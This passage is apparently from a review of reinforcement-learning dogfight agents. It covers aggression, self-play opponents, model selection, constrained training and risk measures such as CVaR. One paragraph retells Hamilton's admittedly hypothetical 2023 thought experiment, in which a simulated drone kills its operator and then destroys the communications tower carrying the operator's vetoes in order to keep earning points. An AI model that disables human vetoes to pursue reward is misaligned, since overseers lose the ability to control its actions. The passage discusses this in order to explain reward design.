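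A clean test would change one term of a single reward, such as the penalty for being hit, in several steps. Starting positions, training opponents and training time would stay the same, and each setting would need several training runs. The researchers should then test all the agents against opponents none of them has faced, and record the angle and distance of every shot and the closest approach in every fight. Pope and colleagues' table separates gun wins from hard-deck wins, but it groups gun wins from behind with those made nose to nose.

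No air-combat paper seems to have done all of this yet. The nearest is probably *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, which changed one reward term for agents fighting two against two in a two-dimensional simulator. The original reward penalised an agent for shooting down its teammate, and the variant also penalised the teammate that was shot. In 1,000 test fights, kills, losses and friendly-fire deaths all fell slightly, while draws rose notably, and the paper interprets this as greater caution. An agent can avoid being shot by its teammate only by staying out of that teammate's line of fire, which may have kept some agents out of close exchanges altogether.

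The same paper found that a reward for keeping away from danger can make an escape policy worse. The policy did best when it received only penalties, including a penalty of 2 for being destroyed. In a variant, the agent also earned 0.1 for each step spent more than 13 km from its opponents and lost 0.1 for each step within 6 km. Twenty steps at a safe distance then offset the penalty for being destroyed, and agents trained this way survived for slightly less time. A second variant rewarded speed as well as distance, and its agents flew out of the permitted area more often.

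Most of the remaining losses for the paper's best fighting policies came when the agent and an opponent faced each other and fired at the same time, with equal chances of a kill. This happened even though their reward already favoured attacks from behind and penalised being shot down at least as much as it rewarded a kill.

An older paper, *Multi-Agent Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning for Efficient and Effective Pilot Training* (Källström and Heintz, 2019), varied a single weight more systematically, though without an enemy aircraft. A simulated aircraft had to reach a target past an air-defence site with a range of 20 km. The weight set the balance between arriving quickly and staying out of range, and the results cover five training runs per setting. Three settings produced routes with high, medium and low exposure to the site, but the published routes come from single runs,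 so they illustrate the effect without measuring it. Källström and Heintz also trained adjustable agents that took the weight as an input. At the most safety-conscious setting, one of the five never reached the target, so caution had a drawback there as well.

Designers of fighting games deliberately adjust aggression because they want opponents with different styles. *Creating Pro-Level AI for a Real-Time Fighting Game Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) adjusts it with three reward weights. Its aggressive agent is penalised more for each step that passes and for being far from its opponent, and it is rewarded more for reducing the opponent's health than for preserving its own. Each of these incentives is a separate cause of risky flying in air combat. Changing all three together produces a more aggressive agent but can't show which change made it more aggressive.

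*Enhancing Player Enjoyment with a Two-Tier DRL and LLM-Based Agent System* (2025) comes closer to measuring style directly. It compares agents trained on a default reward with agents trained on a defensive one, using their average distance from the opponent and how often they use projectiles. Air-combat researchers could easily record similar figures, such as the closest pass and the share of shots taken from in front.

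*Diversity-based Deep Reinforcement Learning Towards Multidimensional Difficulty for Fighting Game AI* (2022) trained agents for the same time with the same settings and varied only their rewards. The agent rewarded for hitting the opponent above all else won 12 of its 50 matches against the other five agents and lost 38. Like Pope and colleagues' aggressive shooter flying alone, it had no extra wins to offset its losses.

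The best-controlled later test comes from car racing. In *Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay*, Capobianco, van Seijen and colleagues (2026) trained an agent for the game Gran Turismo 7 with an adjustable safety margin around other cars, up to 1 metre at the side and 2 metres in front and behind. The further the agent intrudes on the margin, the more reward it loses. The margins vary from race to race during training and the agent observes them, so the researchers can change them on a single trained network. This rules out differences in training time or luck between runs.

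They tested it in five-car races, with two of its cars starting at the back or at the front, and averaged the results over 50 car models. With smaller side margins, the agent gained more places from the back, blocked more aggressively from the front and won more often in both cases, but it also collided more. Larger margins reduced overtaking, collisions and wins.

The same work also shows that rewarding a style for its own sake can reduce an agent's success. In the adventure game Horizon Forbidden West, Capobianco and colleagues varied how strongly an agent was drawn to hand-to-hand combat by changing the reward weight on hand-to-hand damage. At the strongest settings, its win rate fell from nearly 100% to about 40%. Closeness helped the racing agent win because it created chances to overtake, but the adventure-game agent was rewarded for closeness whether or not it helped.

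The racing result is the best available evidence that a penalty for closeness can reduce aggression smoothly, and that the agent wins less often as a result, but it doesn't show how many wins would be lost in a dogfight. Racing cars can often carry on after a collision, and a margin of a metre leaves most of the track open. A 500 ft margin would leave the gun's whole range open, but a fast head-on attacker would have to start turning away well before the margin and so would have less time to fire.

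## Training opponents and selection by win rate

An agent learns how dangerous a head-on attack is only by trying it against its training opponents. If they seldom shoot back accurately, the attack rarely leads to a loss, so even a large penalty for losing does little to discourage it. Developers then choose one of the trained versions, and if they judge by wins alone, they may choose one of the riskier ones. Either inaccurate opponents or selection by wins alone can produce an aggressive agent without any change to the reward.

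### Opponents that can't exploit a head-on attack

Take a reward of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The invented patient policy from earlier wins 50% of its fights and loses 5%, so it scores 0.45. Suppose it does so against everyone. Suppose also that a head-on attack wins 80% and loses 5% against opponents that can't exploit it, but wins 40% and loses 50% against opponents that can. If a share $p$ of the training opponents can exploit it, the attack scores

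$$0.75(1-p) - 0.10p = 0.75 - 0.85p$$

The attack's expected score is more than 0.45 as long as $p$ is below about 0.35. With $p = 0.2$, the attack scores 0.58 and the agent learns it, even though a loss subtracts as much as a win adds. If the agent later meets only opponents that can exploit the attack, the attack scores −0.10, because the agent's estimate of the danger was correct only for the opponents it trained against. The agent can't easily limit the attack to weak opponents, because at the first merge it has seen almost nothing of how the other aircraft fights.

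The practice opponents that Johns Hopkins supplied to the contest's teams varied a lot in how dangerous they were to attack. DeMay and colleagues describe one that flew straight and level and never reacted, so an attacker was never at risk from its gun. A scripted opponent could respond to an attacker closing from behind by slowing sharply to make the attacker overshoot. An agent that met no other counter-move would learn that attacking from behind is risky and attacking from the front is not.

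The closest thing to a controlled test in air combat comes from Tasbas, Sahin and Ure (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Self-play and State Stacking Techniques for Noisy Air Combat*. In their two-dimensional simulator, each agent trained against a regularly updated copy of itself. They varied how often the copy made a random move instead of the one it had learned. Each trained agent then fought 1,000 times against an opponent it had never met:

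| Random moves by the training opponent | Wins | Losses | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 726 | 99 | 175 |
| 20% | 753 | 102 | 145 |
| 50% | 758 | 109 | 133 |
| 90% | 574 | 309 | 117 |

All the agents in the table were trained with the same reward, but the one whose training opponent moved mostly at random lost about three times as often as the others. This supports the general point about weak opponents but not the specific one about head-on attacks, because an agent in this simulator wins by getting behind its target and a head-on shot scores nothing. The extra losses may just reflect worse flying.

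### Self-play in the Coliseum

Self-play is supposed to solve the problem of weak opponents, because the opponents improve along with the agent. DeMay and colleagues trained their agents this way in a framework called the Coliseum. It draws each opponent from a store of the agent's earlier versions, picking stronger ones more often, and checks the agent's win ratio at intervals. Once the ratio reaches a target, the framework adds a copy of the agent to the store and moves the task one step closer to the full dogfight.

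DeMay and colleagues don't give the target or explain how draws affect the ratio, and the treatment of draws affects how much aggression the promotion rule favours. If a draw counts as a failure to win, an agent that survives every fight but draws half of them may never reach the target, while one that wins more often but also dies more often is stored as an opponent for later agents. The rule then works like a success-rate objective, regardless of what the reward contains.

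The Coliseum estimates each version's strength with Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a 200-point lead means an expected score of about 76%. But a single number can't show which styles beat which. If A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each in 75% of fights, all three end up with the same rating, although each usually loses to one of the others.

The opponents in such a store can also converge on one style. Suppose version 5 learns a head-on attack and beats earlier versions that never had to defend against it. Version 5 enters the store as the strongest opponent, so version 6 meets it often. Version 6 could respond by aiming slightly better in the same head-on pass, or by learning to dodge the pass and counter-attack. Slightly better aim wins more fights immediately, while a half-learned dodge probably loses. After several rounds, the strongest stored opponents are all head-on attackers,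 and the agent rarely meets a competent opponent that fights in any other way. This mechanism is plausible, but DeMay and colleagues don't report whether it happened in the Coliseum.

Drone-racing agents have faced the same lack of variety in their training opponents. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), 75% of the training opponents are earlier versions of the agent itself. The rest come from 20 fixed policies, added because self-play opponents tend to share the same strategies. Four of the 20 were trained only for lap time and ignore other drones. An agent that relies on others giving way should quickly learn from these four that some opponents won't. An air-combat agent that relies on its opponent turning away from a near-collision would need similar practice against opponents that don't turn away.

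### Heron's league

Heron built variety into its training early on. Tech Monitor quoted Benjamin Bell as saying after the contest that the final agent, Falco, had trained against 102 others with different flight patterns, reward structures and neural networks. He called this the second most important thing Heron had done differently, after the way the agent controlled the aircraft, and thought it had made Falco robust enough to beat any opponent.

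Giving the opponents different rewards should help prevent the league from settling on one style. An opponent rewarded for staying alive might dodge a head-on pass, while one rewarded for damage might accept it. But different styles don't guarantee that any opponent can exploit the attack. If none of the 102 opponents aimed as well as Falco, the odds in a head-on pass favoured Falco against the entire league. Heron's Brett Darcey thought the tactic had emerged in the league, but Heron hasn't published the members' rewards or their results against Falco, so it isn't clear whether Falco learned there to take risks or only learned that its aim made the risks small. Retraining Falco against a league with several opponents that aim as well as it does would help settle this.

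Some leagues also include "exploiters", agents trained specifically to find weaknesses in the others. *Reinforcement Learning* tested a league for a fighting game in which each side had one main agent and three exploiters. The league produced the highest Elo rating of the five methods compared, although it trained for much longer than some of them. Bell's account doesn't mention exploiters. An obvious way to test the head-on attack would have been to train one to survive Falco's first pass.

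### When one side stops being a threat

Self-play can also become one-sided. Greco trained two agents in turn, each against a frozen copy of the other, and the gap in their remaining health widened during training. In the final test fights, one agent landed about nine hits for every hit it took. Greco concludes that long self-play may produce one dominant agent instead of a balanced pair, and suggests league training as a remedy. The thesis doesn't report shot angles, so it doesn't show whether the agents preferred head-on attacks.

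*AgilePE* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found the same imbalance with small drones, where a pursuer tries to keep an evader in view. When the two trained only against each other's latest versions, the pursuer ended up keeping the evader in view more than 90% of the time, partly because the evader's performance had collapsed. Against a simple scripted evader, the pursuer managed between 28% and 58% at different stages of training, with no steady improvement.

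Self-play scores reveal an imbalance between two agents, but they can hide a loss of skill against other opponents. In *Territory Paint Wars*, Singh (2026) trained two agents on a grid game in which each tries to claim the most tiles. Their results against each other stayed near 50–50 throughout, but one agent's win rate against an opponent making random moves fell from 73.5% to 21.6%, because the two had adapted to each other and lost the ability to play well against others. When the random opponent replaced the training partner in a fifth of the games, that win rate averaged 77.1% over ten training runs. The collapse comes from a single run, and the game doesn't involve aircraft. But it shows why a developer can't use a balanced self-play record to determine whether a risky attack works in general or only on the training partner.

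Choosing stored opponents more carefully helps, but has its own costs. Pope and colleagues trained their agent against 30 opponents as well as itself, and gave it more fights against those it found hard. Each opponent's share of the fights could vary between 0.2% and 11.7%, so even the easiest came up about once in 500 fights. Tang and colleagues compared even sampling from stored opponents with sampling that favours the hard ones. The pursuer did slightly better with the hard ones, keeping a scripted evader in view 88% of the time instead of 81%. The evader did worse. A simple scripted pursuer kept its final version in view 30% of the time, compared with 5% under even sampling. (The paper's text credits the 81% to the evader, but a high figure is good for the pursuer.)

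### Does the aggression survive unfamiliar opponents?

No air-combat study seems to have compared how often an agent attacks head-on against familiar and unfamiliar opponents. The best indication comes from the contest, where Falco fought Banger much as it had fought other software. Pope and colleagues report that their agent also took aggressive shots from head-on and from the side against its human opponents. Neither agent had trained against a person, so their aggression didn't depend on meeting familiar opponents. Pope and colleagues' agent did adjust somewhat, though, using its three policies in clearly different proportions against an aircraft that manoeuvred at random than against a copy of itself.

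*Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* tested its teams against opponents that used their attacking policy 70% of the time, up from 40% in training. The hierarchical teams chose to attack between 56% and 77% of the time and won 80% to 90% of their fights. The paper doesn't give their attack rate against the training opponents, so it isn't clear whether they became bolder or more cautious. The test opponents were only partly unfamiliar, because they used the same set of policies as in training.

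In Tang and colleagues' study, the pursuer became more careful when it faced an evader that spun unusually fast. It kept its distance and made small corrections to its aim, apparently because closing in tended to make it overshoot. The study illustrates this with a single example and gives no counts. The evader was also unarmed, so the pursuer's caution helped it aim more than it helped it survive.

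Researchers more often report wins. Lv, Wang and colleagues, in *An autonomous decision-making method for beyond visual range air combat*, tested their agent against ten expert systems with very different tactics, and highlight its win rate and speed of learning. *Dynamic and adaptive learning for autonomous decision making* (2025) matches the difficulty of the training opponents to the agent's current performance to make it more effective. Chen, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Dogfight Decision-Making for Air Combat Based on Reinforcement Learning*, report losses to gunfire separately. Their agent trained against a changing selection of stored opponents. Against four opponents built by other methods, it shot down the opponent in 12% to 38% of fights and was shot down in at most 3.4%, so whatever its style, it was not losing an aircraft for each one it shot down.

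A good record against many opponents doesn't rule out a serious weakness, however. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes an attack on KataGo, a leading Go program, by opponents trained to beat it. These opponents won more than 97% of their games by luring KataGo into blunders, although amateur players could beat them easily. An agent that always attacks head-on is predictable, so it should be a good target for the same method.

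### Choosing the final agent

Training the same agent several times gives different policies, because the starting network and the practice fights vary. Suppose a team trains three agents with a reward that charges as much for a loss as it pays for a win, and gets these invented results:

| Agent | Wins | Losses | Draws | Wins minus losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 50% | 6% | 44% | 44 |
| Middling | 55% | 13% | 32% | 42 |
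| Bold | 60% | 20% | 20% | 40 |

The three agents score almost equally on the reward used to train them. If the team picks the agent with the most wins, it gets the bold one, which loses more than three times as often as the steady one. Counting only wins ignores the penalty for losing, even though that penalty shaped all three agents in training. The team would pick the steady agent if it subtracted losses from wins.

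Subtracting losses works only if the team runs enough tests. It would take roughly 2,500 fights per agent to establish that a combined score of 44 is better than one of 40, but the difference between losing 6% and losing 20% of fights would usually be clear after 100 fights each. A team that cares about losing aircraft should therefore check the loss rate as well as the combined score.

Pope and colleagues chose which version of their agent to enter by subtracting losses from wins. Version 9b had the best total, 134 over 300 test fights. It also had the most wins and the fewest losses, so they would have chosen it by wins alone too. Without 9b, they would have chosen version 9a by wins alone, since it had 185 to version 11b's 184, but version 11b by wins minus losses, since it had 11 fewer losses.

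The choice of test opponents may have mattered more than the formula. Pope and colleagues picked three test opponents because they resembled earlier versions of the other teams' agents. But two of them, the shooting policies, were also part of 9b, and 9b's training opponents included earlier versions and individual policies, so it had probably practised against all three. None of the three both aimed accurately and kept closing in, the combination with which Falco beat 9b in the final.

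The contest added a further stage of selection. The agent with more kills won each knockout round, and the overall winner received most of the public attention. An agent that survived its fights by drawing them would have been eliminated early, so Falco's style is a poor guide to how reinforcement-learned agents fight in general.

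## Teaching an agent to value survival: penalties, constraints and risk measures

The simplest way to make an agent protect its aircraft is to penalise losing it. In *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, the fighting policy receives a reward of between 1 and 2 for a kill. It receives a penalty of 2 for being shot down or shooting down a teammate, and a penalty of 5 for flying out of the permitted area.

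### Penalties and the gaps they leave

The penalty for leaving the area is therefore larger than the maximum reward for two kills, but the penalty for being shot down isn't. An agent that destroys two opponents and is then shot down ends with a total reward between 0 and 2, so trading one aircraft for two is usually still a net gain.

The penalty also didn't eliminate head-on exchanges of fire, which caused most of the remaining losses. Suppose two aircraft fire at each other, each with a 70% chance of destroying the other, which is the hit probability of one of the paper's two aircraft types. If a kill earns 1 and being destroyed carries a penalty of 2, the expected reward is 0.7 − 1.4 = −0.7, which seems a good reason to avoid the exchange.

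But turning away from an opponent that is already aiming is dangerous too. If turning away carries a 50% chance of being shot down and no chance of a kill, its expected reward is −1.0, so the agent should stay and shoot. Turning away would score better only if the penalty exceeded 3.5. If turning away were as dangerous as staying, no penalty would be large enough. To avoid the exchange, the agent has to act earlier, while it still has a safer option.

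A large penalty for losing can produce the opposite failure, an agent that won't fight. The TABX simulator's agents avoided fighting when the penalty for a loss was no larger than the reward for a win. The stage of training probably matters. If an agent can always flee for a score of 0, fighting is worthwhile only while the ratio of the loss penalty to the win reward is below $W/L$, the agent's chance of winning divided by its chance of losing. An agent that wins 50% of its fights and loses 5% will keep fighting until the penalty reaches 10 times the reward. A beginner that wins 5% and loses 60% does better by fleeing once the penalty exceeds a twelfth of the reward, and if it flees from the start, it never gets the practice that would make fighting worthwhile.

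Some measurements of caution come from the same hierarchical design. It includes a commander, a policy that orders each aircraft to attack or escape. The paper tested 16 versions of it, in eight pairs. In each pair, one commander could choose which opponent to attack, while the other could only order an attack on the nearest. Averaging the results gives:

| Commander | Orders to escape | Wins | Losses | Draws |
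|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could choose the target | 13% | 56% | 20% | 24% |
| Could not choose | 26% | 48% | 21% | 30% |

In all eight pairs, the commander that ordered more escapes won less, drew more and lost slightly more. The missing choice of target probably explains part of this, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of caution. Still, ordering twice as many escapes didn't make these teams safer. Fleeing was itself risky, since the escape policy couldn't reliably get away from the strongest fighting policy.

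The commander's reward gives a kill and a loss equal weight, at 1 each. The policy that decides whether to fight therefore puts less weight on survival than the policy that does the fighting.

In *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat Maneuvering* (2023), an earlier version of the design, the escape agents could still fire their weapons but learned to collect more reward by fleeing than by killing. The paper calls this correct behaviour, which it is for an escape policy. A fighting policy that mostly fled would be useless, so training the two separately probably helps.

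A penalty on one action can also leave an agent free to reach the same end by another. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described a thought experiment at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in May 2023. A simulated drone earned points for destroying missile sites, and it killed the operator who kept vetoing its attacks. When training penalised killing the operator, the drone destroyed the communications tower that carried the vetoes. Hamilton first presented this as a real test, but he soon explained that he had misspoken and that the Air Force had never run such a simulation.

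It is therefore not evidence of how real agents behave, but its logic is sound. The added penalty discouraged one way around the veto but left the reward for vetoed targets in place. Rewarding only approved targets would have been a better fix, because an agent cut off from its operator could not earn any reward.

### Limits on how often an agent may lose

Designers have no obvious way to work out how large a penalty should be. *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* chose the weights on the outcome, position and missile threat by experiment, then kept them fixed. Designers can instead choose an acceptable loss rate and let training find the penalty that achieves it.

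This makes the task a constrained decision problem, which *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2018) defines by adding expected cumulative costs to the usual problem of maximising reward. For a policy $\pi$, let $J_r(\pi)$ be the expected total reward, $J_c(\pi)$ the expected total cost and $d$ the limit:

$$\text{maximise } J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d$$

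If the cost function assigns 1 to being shot down and 0 to everything else, $J_c$ is the chance of being shot down. A commander who doesn't know how many wins an aircraft is worth may still be able to say that a 10% loss rate is too high.

The most common training method turns the limit back into a penalty, but an adjustable one. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025), a paper on self-driving cars, gives the combined objective as

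$$\min_{\pi}\max_{\lambda \ge 0}\; -J_r(\pi) + \lambda\,(J_c(\pi) - d)$$

where $\lambda$, the multiplier, is the current price of one unit of cost. Training alternates between improving the policy at that price and adjusting the price:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_c(\pi) - d)\big)$$

with $\eta$ a small step size. If the agent exceeds the limit, the price rises. If it stays below the limit, the price falls, though never below zero.

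In the invented example from earlier, the head-on attack wins 60% of fights and loses 30%, while patient manoeuvring wins 50% and loses 5%. Suppose only wins earn reward and the limit on losses is 10%. With $\lambda$ at 0, the agent attacks and loses 30% of its fights, so $\lambda$ rises. Once $\lambda$ passes the break-even value of 0.4, the patient policy scores higher and losses drop to 5%. Because losses are now below the limit, $\lambda$ falls, and the agent goes back to attacking once $\lambda$ is below 0.4.

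Training can swing back and forth like this for a long time. The best solution is for the agent to attack head-on in 20% of fights and manoeuvre patiently in the rest. It then wins 52% of fights and loses exactly 10%, the maximum allowed, because the objective gives no reward for reducing losses below that limit.

The multiplier method's main known weakness is that the policy may break the limit during training. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019) notes that this happens often, because the current value of $\lambda$ may produce an unsafe policy. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) similarly finds no strict guarantee until training has converged. The survey also describes an alternative, Constrained Policy Optimization, which restricts each update so that the expected cost can't rise beyond a small tolerance and the limit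 nearly holds throughout training.

A crash during simulator training wastes only computer time, so the weakness matters mainly for the version of the agent that the developer keeps. If training stops just after the agent has swung back to attacking, the saved version may lose 30% of its fights even though the average over recent training met the limit. The developer would have to test that version separately.

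An unrealistically low limit makes the agent over-cautious again. In the example, both policies exceed a limit of 2%, so $\lambda$ keeps rising until winning hardly matters, and the agent eventually learns to fly away if it can.

A limit on the average also differs from a limit on every flight. Suppose the cost is the number of seconds spent within 500 ft of the other aircraft, and the limit is an average of 0.1 seconds per flight. An agent could meet it by staying clear in 99 flights and spending 10 seconds inside the bubble in the hundredth. It could also fly safely from good starting positions and recklessly from bad ones. If $C$ is the cost of a single flight, the two requirements are

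$$\mathbb{E}[C] \le d \qquad \text{and} \qquad P(C \le d) = 1$$

and the one on the right is much stricter. Some methods go further and replace the limit on the total with a limit on every step. *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* calls this conservative, since it rules out brief breaches that the total would have allowed.

No policy can guarantee survival in every fight against a capable opponent, so a realistic constraint on being shot down limits the average number of losses or the probability of a loss. Staying above the hard deck depends almost entirely on the agent's own flying, so it is reasonable to apply that limit to every flight. Separation falls between these two cases because the opponent can also close the distance. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats cost budgets and hard constraints as separate requirements, and covers both controllers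 that enforce limits during flight and methods that only change training.

The air-combat rewards described so far all use penalties set in advance, so it isn't clear how well an adjustable multiplier would work in a dogfight. Self-play might make the multiplier harder to tune, because the same policy loses more often as the opponent improves, and $\lambda$ has to keep changing in response.

### Judging a policy by its worst fights

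A developer can also leave the rewards alone and change how training summarises them. *Risk-Sensitive Mission Planning for Multi-Target On-Orbit Inspection via Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study of spacecraft inspection, defines a risk measure as something that converts a distribution of returns into a single value an agent can optimise. The average is the risk-neutral choice. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average of only the worst outcomes. Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation*, write it as

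$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha Z_u\,du$$

where $Z_u$ is the return at the point $u$ of the way up from worst to best. With $\alpha = 0.25$, only the worst quarter of outcomes counts. With $\alpha = 1$, everything counts and CVaR equals the ordinary average.

A risk measure can reverse an agent's choice. Suppose a win earns 1, a draw 0 and a loss −0.2. That penalty is half the break-even value, so an agent that maximises its average reward attacks head-on. The table also includes an agent that always flies away and draws.

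| Fights counted | Attack head-on | Manoeuvre for position | Fly away |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0 |
| Worst half | 0.08 | −0.02 | 0 |
| Worst quarter | −0.20 | −0.04 | 0 |
| Worst 5% | −0.20 | −0.20 | 0 |

The head-on attacker loses every fight in the worst quarter of its fights. The patient agent loses only a fifth of its worst quarter and draws the rest, so it now scores higher. At 5%, CVaR covers only the worst twentieth of fights, which are all losses for both policies, so an agent that loses 30% of its fights gets the same score as one that loses 5%.

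Flying away is a bigger problem because it beats both ways of fighting whenever $\alpha$ is below 0.46. Above that, the head-on attack is best, so no value of $\alpha$ makes patient manoeuvring the best of the three. Raising the penalty for a loss to 1 makes patient manoeuvring best for every $\alpha$ above 0.55. In this example, the developer can get sensible caution by improving the penalty, but not by using CVaR alone.

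A success-rate objective gives both a loss and a draw a score of 0, so CVaR, like ordinary risk aversion, can't favour a policy that survives more often but wins less often.

The spacecraft study uses a different measure, mean–variance, which subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average return. In the example above, the patient policy is best when that multiple is between about 0.9 and 1.9. But this measure penalises unexpectedly good results as well as bad ones, and an agent that loses every fight incurs no penalty because its results don't vary.

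To use CVaR, an agent must predict more than the average return. In distributional reinforcement learning, a network learns the whole range of returns that might follow each action. The agent then chooses the action with the best average over the worst part of that range. Developers can change $\alpha$ without retraining the network.

Good numbers are available for small drones. *Autonomous Navigation at the Nano-Scale* (2026), a survey, calls risk-neutral behaviour dangerous for such fragile aircraft. Liu, van Kampen and de Croon (2022), in *Adaptive Risk-Tendency*, trained a palm-sized drone to reach a goal 5 to 7 metres away, using four lasers that each detect obstacles in one direction. Reaching the goal earned 50 and a collision cost 25. They tested each setting in 100 random simulated rooms, and with 12 obstacles the results were:

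| $\alpha$ | Reached the goal | Collided | Ran out of time | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (risk-neutral) | 57% | 41% | 2% | 8.1 s |
| 0.5 | 66% | 28% | 6% | 9.5 s |
| 0.25 | 67% | 25% | 8% | 13.2 s |
| 0.1 | 59% | 17% | 24% | 18.5 s |
| Adjusted during flight | 70% | 15% | 15% | 11.8 s |

Lowering $\alpha$ from 1, the risk-neutral setting, to 0.1 cut the drone's collisions by more than half, but almost all the flights it saved ran out of time instead of reaching the goal. This is similar to an air-combat agent surviving by staying out of the fight. A moderate $\alpha$ did better on both counts than the risk-neutral setting. With only two obstacles, $\alpha$ hardly mattered.

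In the last row, the drone adjusted $\alpha$ itself. It reduced $\alpha$ when the lower half of its predicted returns became more spread out, which served as a sign of uncertainty. It flew fast in the open and carefully among obstacles. Liu and his coauthors report that this method also performed better in real flights.

Zhang and colleagues could not reproduce the self-adjusting method's advantage. In their version of the indoor task, a fixed $\alpha$ of 0.5 succeeded in 70.2% of simulated flights and collided in 6.2%, while the self-adjusting method succeeded in 68.7% and collided in 6.0%. Their own method varies the weight on every part of the predicted range during training, then plans for the least favourable weighting within a set limit. It succeeded in 84.3% of flights and collided in 7.0%, so the drone reached the goal more often but was no safer in that test.

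They also tested a boat among obstacles and hidden currents, where a low $\alpha$ did much more harm. In the hardest setting, a boat using the standard method succeeded 73% of the time at $\alpha = 1$, 43% at 0.5 and 17% at 0.25. Even in the easiest setting, success fell from 93% to 31%. Almost all of the cautious boats' failures there were collisions, which in this study include leaving the area, rather than timeouts, so lowering $\alpha$ increased the outcome it was supposed to prevent.

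Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a low $\alpha$ discarding information. As the 5% row in the invented example suggests, if the worst outcomes of every action look about equally bad, small prediction errors could determine which action the boat takes. Training may also have contributed, since the standard boat had learned only with $\alpha = 1$, whereas Liu and his coauthors had trained their drone with a random $\alpha$ in each episode. But the boat trained with Zhang and colleagues' own method did even worse at $\alpha = 0.25$, with 9% success, so varied training isn't always enough.

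Choosing $\alpha$ is hard even in simple tasks. *Automatic Risk Adaptation in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2021) tested values of $\alpha$ in steps of 0.1 on an agent that could only turn or move forward, in winds of varying direction and strength. Failure rates depended on the combination of $\alpha$ and wind, and the paper concludes that users won't easily identify the right value.

Caution also depends on recognising danger in time. *Anticipatory Risk-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Safe Flight Through Dynamic Clutter* (2026) trained drones to fly through corridors with obstacles moving at up to 5 metres per second, using a risk map as an additional training signal. In the paper's example flights, drones trained without the map flew aggressively and nearly collided. A combat agent that can't foresee where the opponent's nose will point has the same problem, however heavily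 the reward penalises being hit.

All these results concern obstacles, and no dogfight study seems to have published comparable figures. Unlike an obstacle, an opponent would take advantage of a drone that slows down, so the best $\alpha$ in a dogfight may be higher than these results suggest.

### Setting the weight on safety after training

With a fixed penalty, limit or risk measure, the developer has to choose one trade-off before seeing how the agent flies. Multi-objective reinforcement learning avoids this by keeping a separate reward for each aim. Gorton and colleagues consider it a natural fit for fighter pilots, whose aims often conflict.

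Källström and Heintz (2019), in *Tunable Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulation using Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrate the method on an 8-by-8 grid. The agent has to collect two items and can either cross a busy road or take a detour. The weights on time, road use and collisions are inputs to the network, along with the view of the grid. Training draws new weights at random for each episode, so a single network learns to act on many combinations. Afterwards, a user can set the weights directly:

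| Setting | Cost of each step | Extra cost of a step on the road | Cost of a collision | Steps taken | Collisions per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 1 | 20 | 50 | 28.6 | 0.00 |
| Slow and safe | 1 | 0 | 50 | 25.3 | 0.26 |
| Fast and safe | 5 | 0 | 50 | 20.9 | 0.44 |
| Always fast | 10 | 10 | 10 | 14.2 | 2.14 |

The collision penalty is 50 in three of the four settings, yet the number of collisions ranges from zero to nearly one every two episodes. A penalty's effect depends on its size relative to the penalty for time. Only the setting that also penalises using the road eliminates collisions almost entirely. In a dogfight, the equivalent would be to penalise entering the 500 ft bubble as well as colliding.

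Källström and Heintz also trained a separate agent for each fixed combination of weights. The one trained only for "always fast" averaged 28.7 steps, twice as many as the adjustable agent. It often took the detour even though its reward penalised time heavily, and it earned less as a result. Training had got stuck on an overcautious policy. In the two middle settings, however, the fixed agents had fewer collisions than the adjustable one (0.15 against 0.26 and 0.26 against 0.44) despite half as much training, so making the agent adjustable seems to have made it somewhat less precise.

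Källström and Heintz later applied the method to an air-combat simulator used for training pilots. In *Agent Coordination in Air Combat Simulation using Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), they trained a strike aircraft and an escort to approach a target protected by air defences. The escort can jam the defenders' radar, but only if the two aircraft line up properly with the target. One weight sets the balance between arriving quickly and flying in this protected formation.

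In an example flight at the safer setting, the aircraft lined up before entering the defended area and took 179 seconds. At the faster setting, they entered before lining up properly and took 141 seconds. Over 1,000 simulations, the average safety score fell from −358 at the safer setting to −485 at the faster one, while the average time score improved from −396 to −339. The safety scores varied a lot between simulations, with a standard deviation of around 300. They measure only formation and alignment, so the results don't show how many more aircraft the defences would have shot down at the faster setting.

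An adjustable weight suits pilot training particularly well because an instructor can make the simulated opponent bolder or more careful for each student. In real operations, priorities may also change during a mission. *Model-Based Actor-Critic for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Utility Functions* (Källström and Heintz) addresses how to adapt a policy efficiently when that happens.

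Fu and Yang balance speed and survival without an adjustable weight by training separate policies for safe cruising, avoiding detection and breaking through enemy defences. A controller switches to whichever policy has the largest predicted advantage for its best action. Their drone completed 88% of its simulated missions and was exposed to the enemy an average of 0.24 times per mission. After training, users can make the drone more cautious only by changing the controller.

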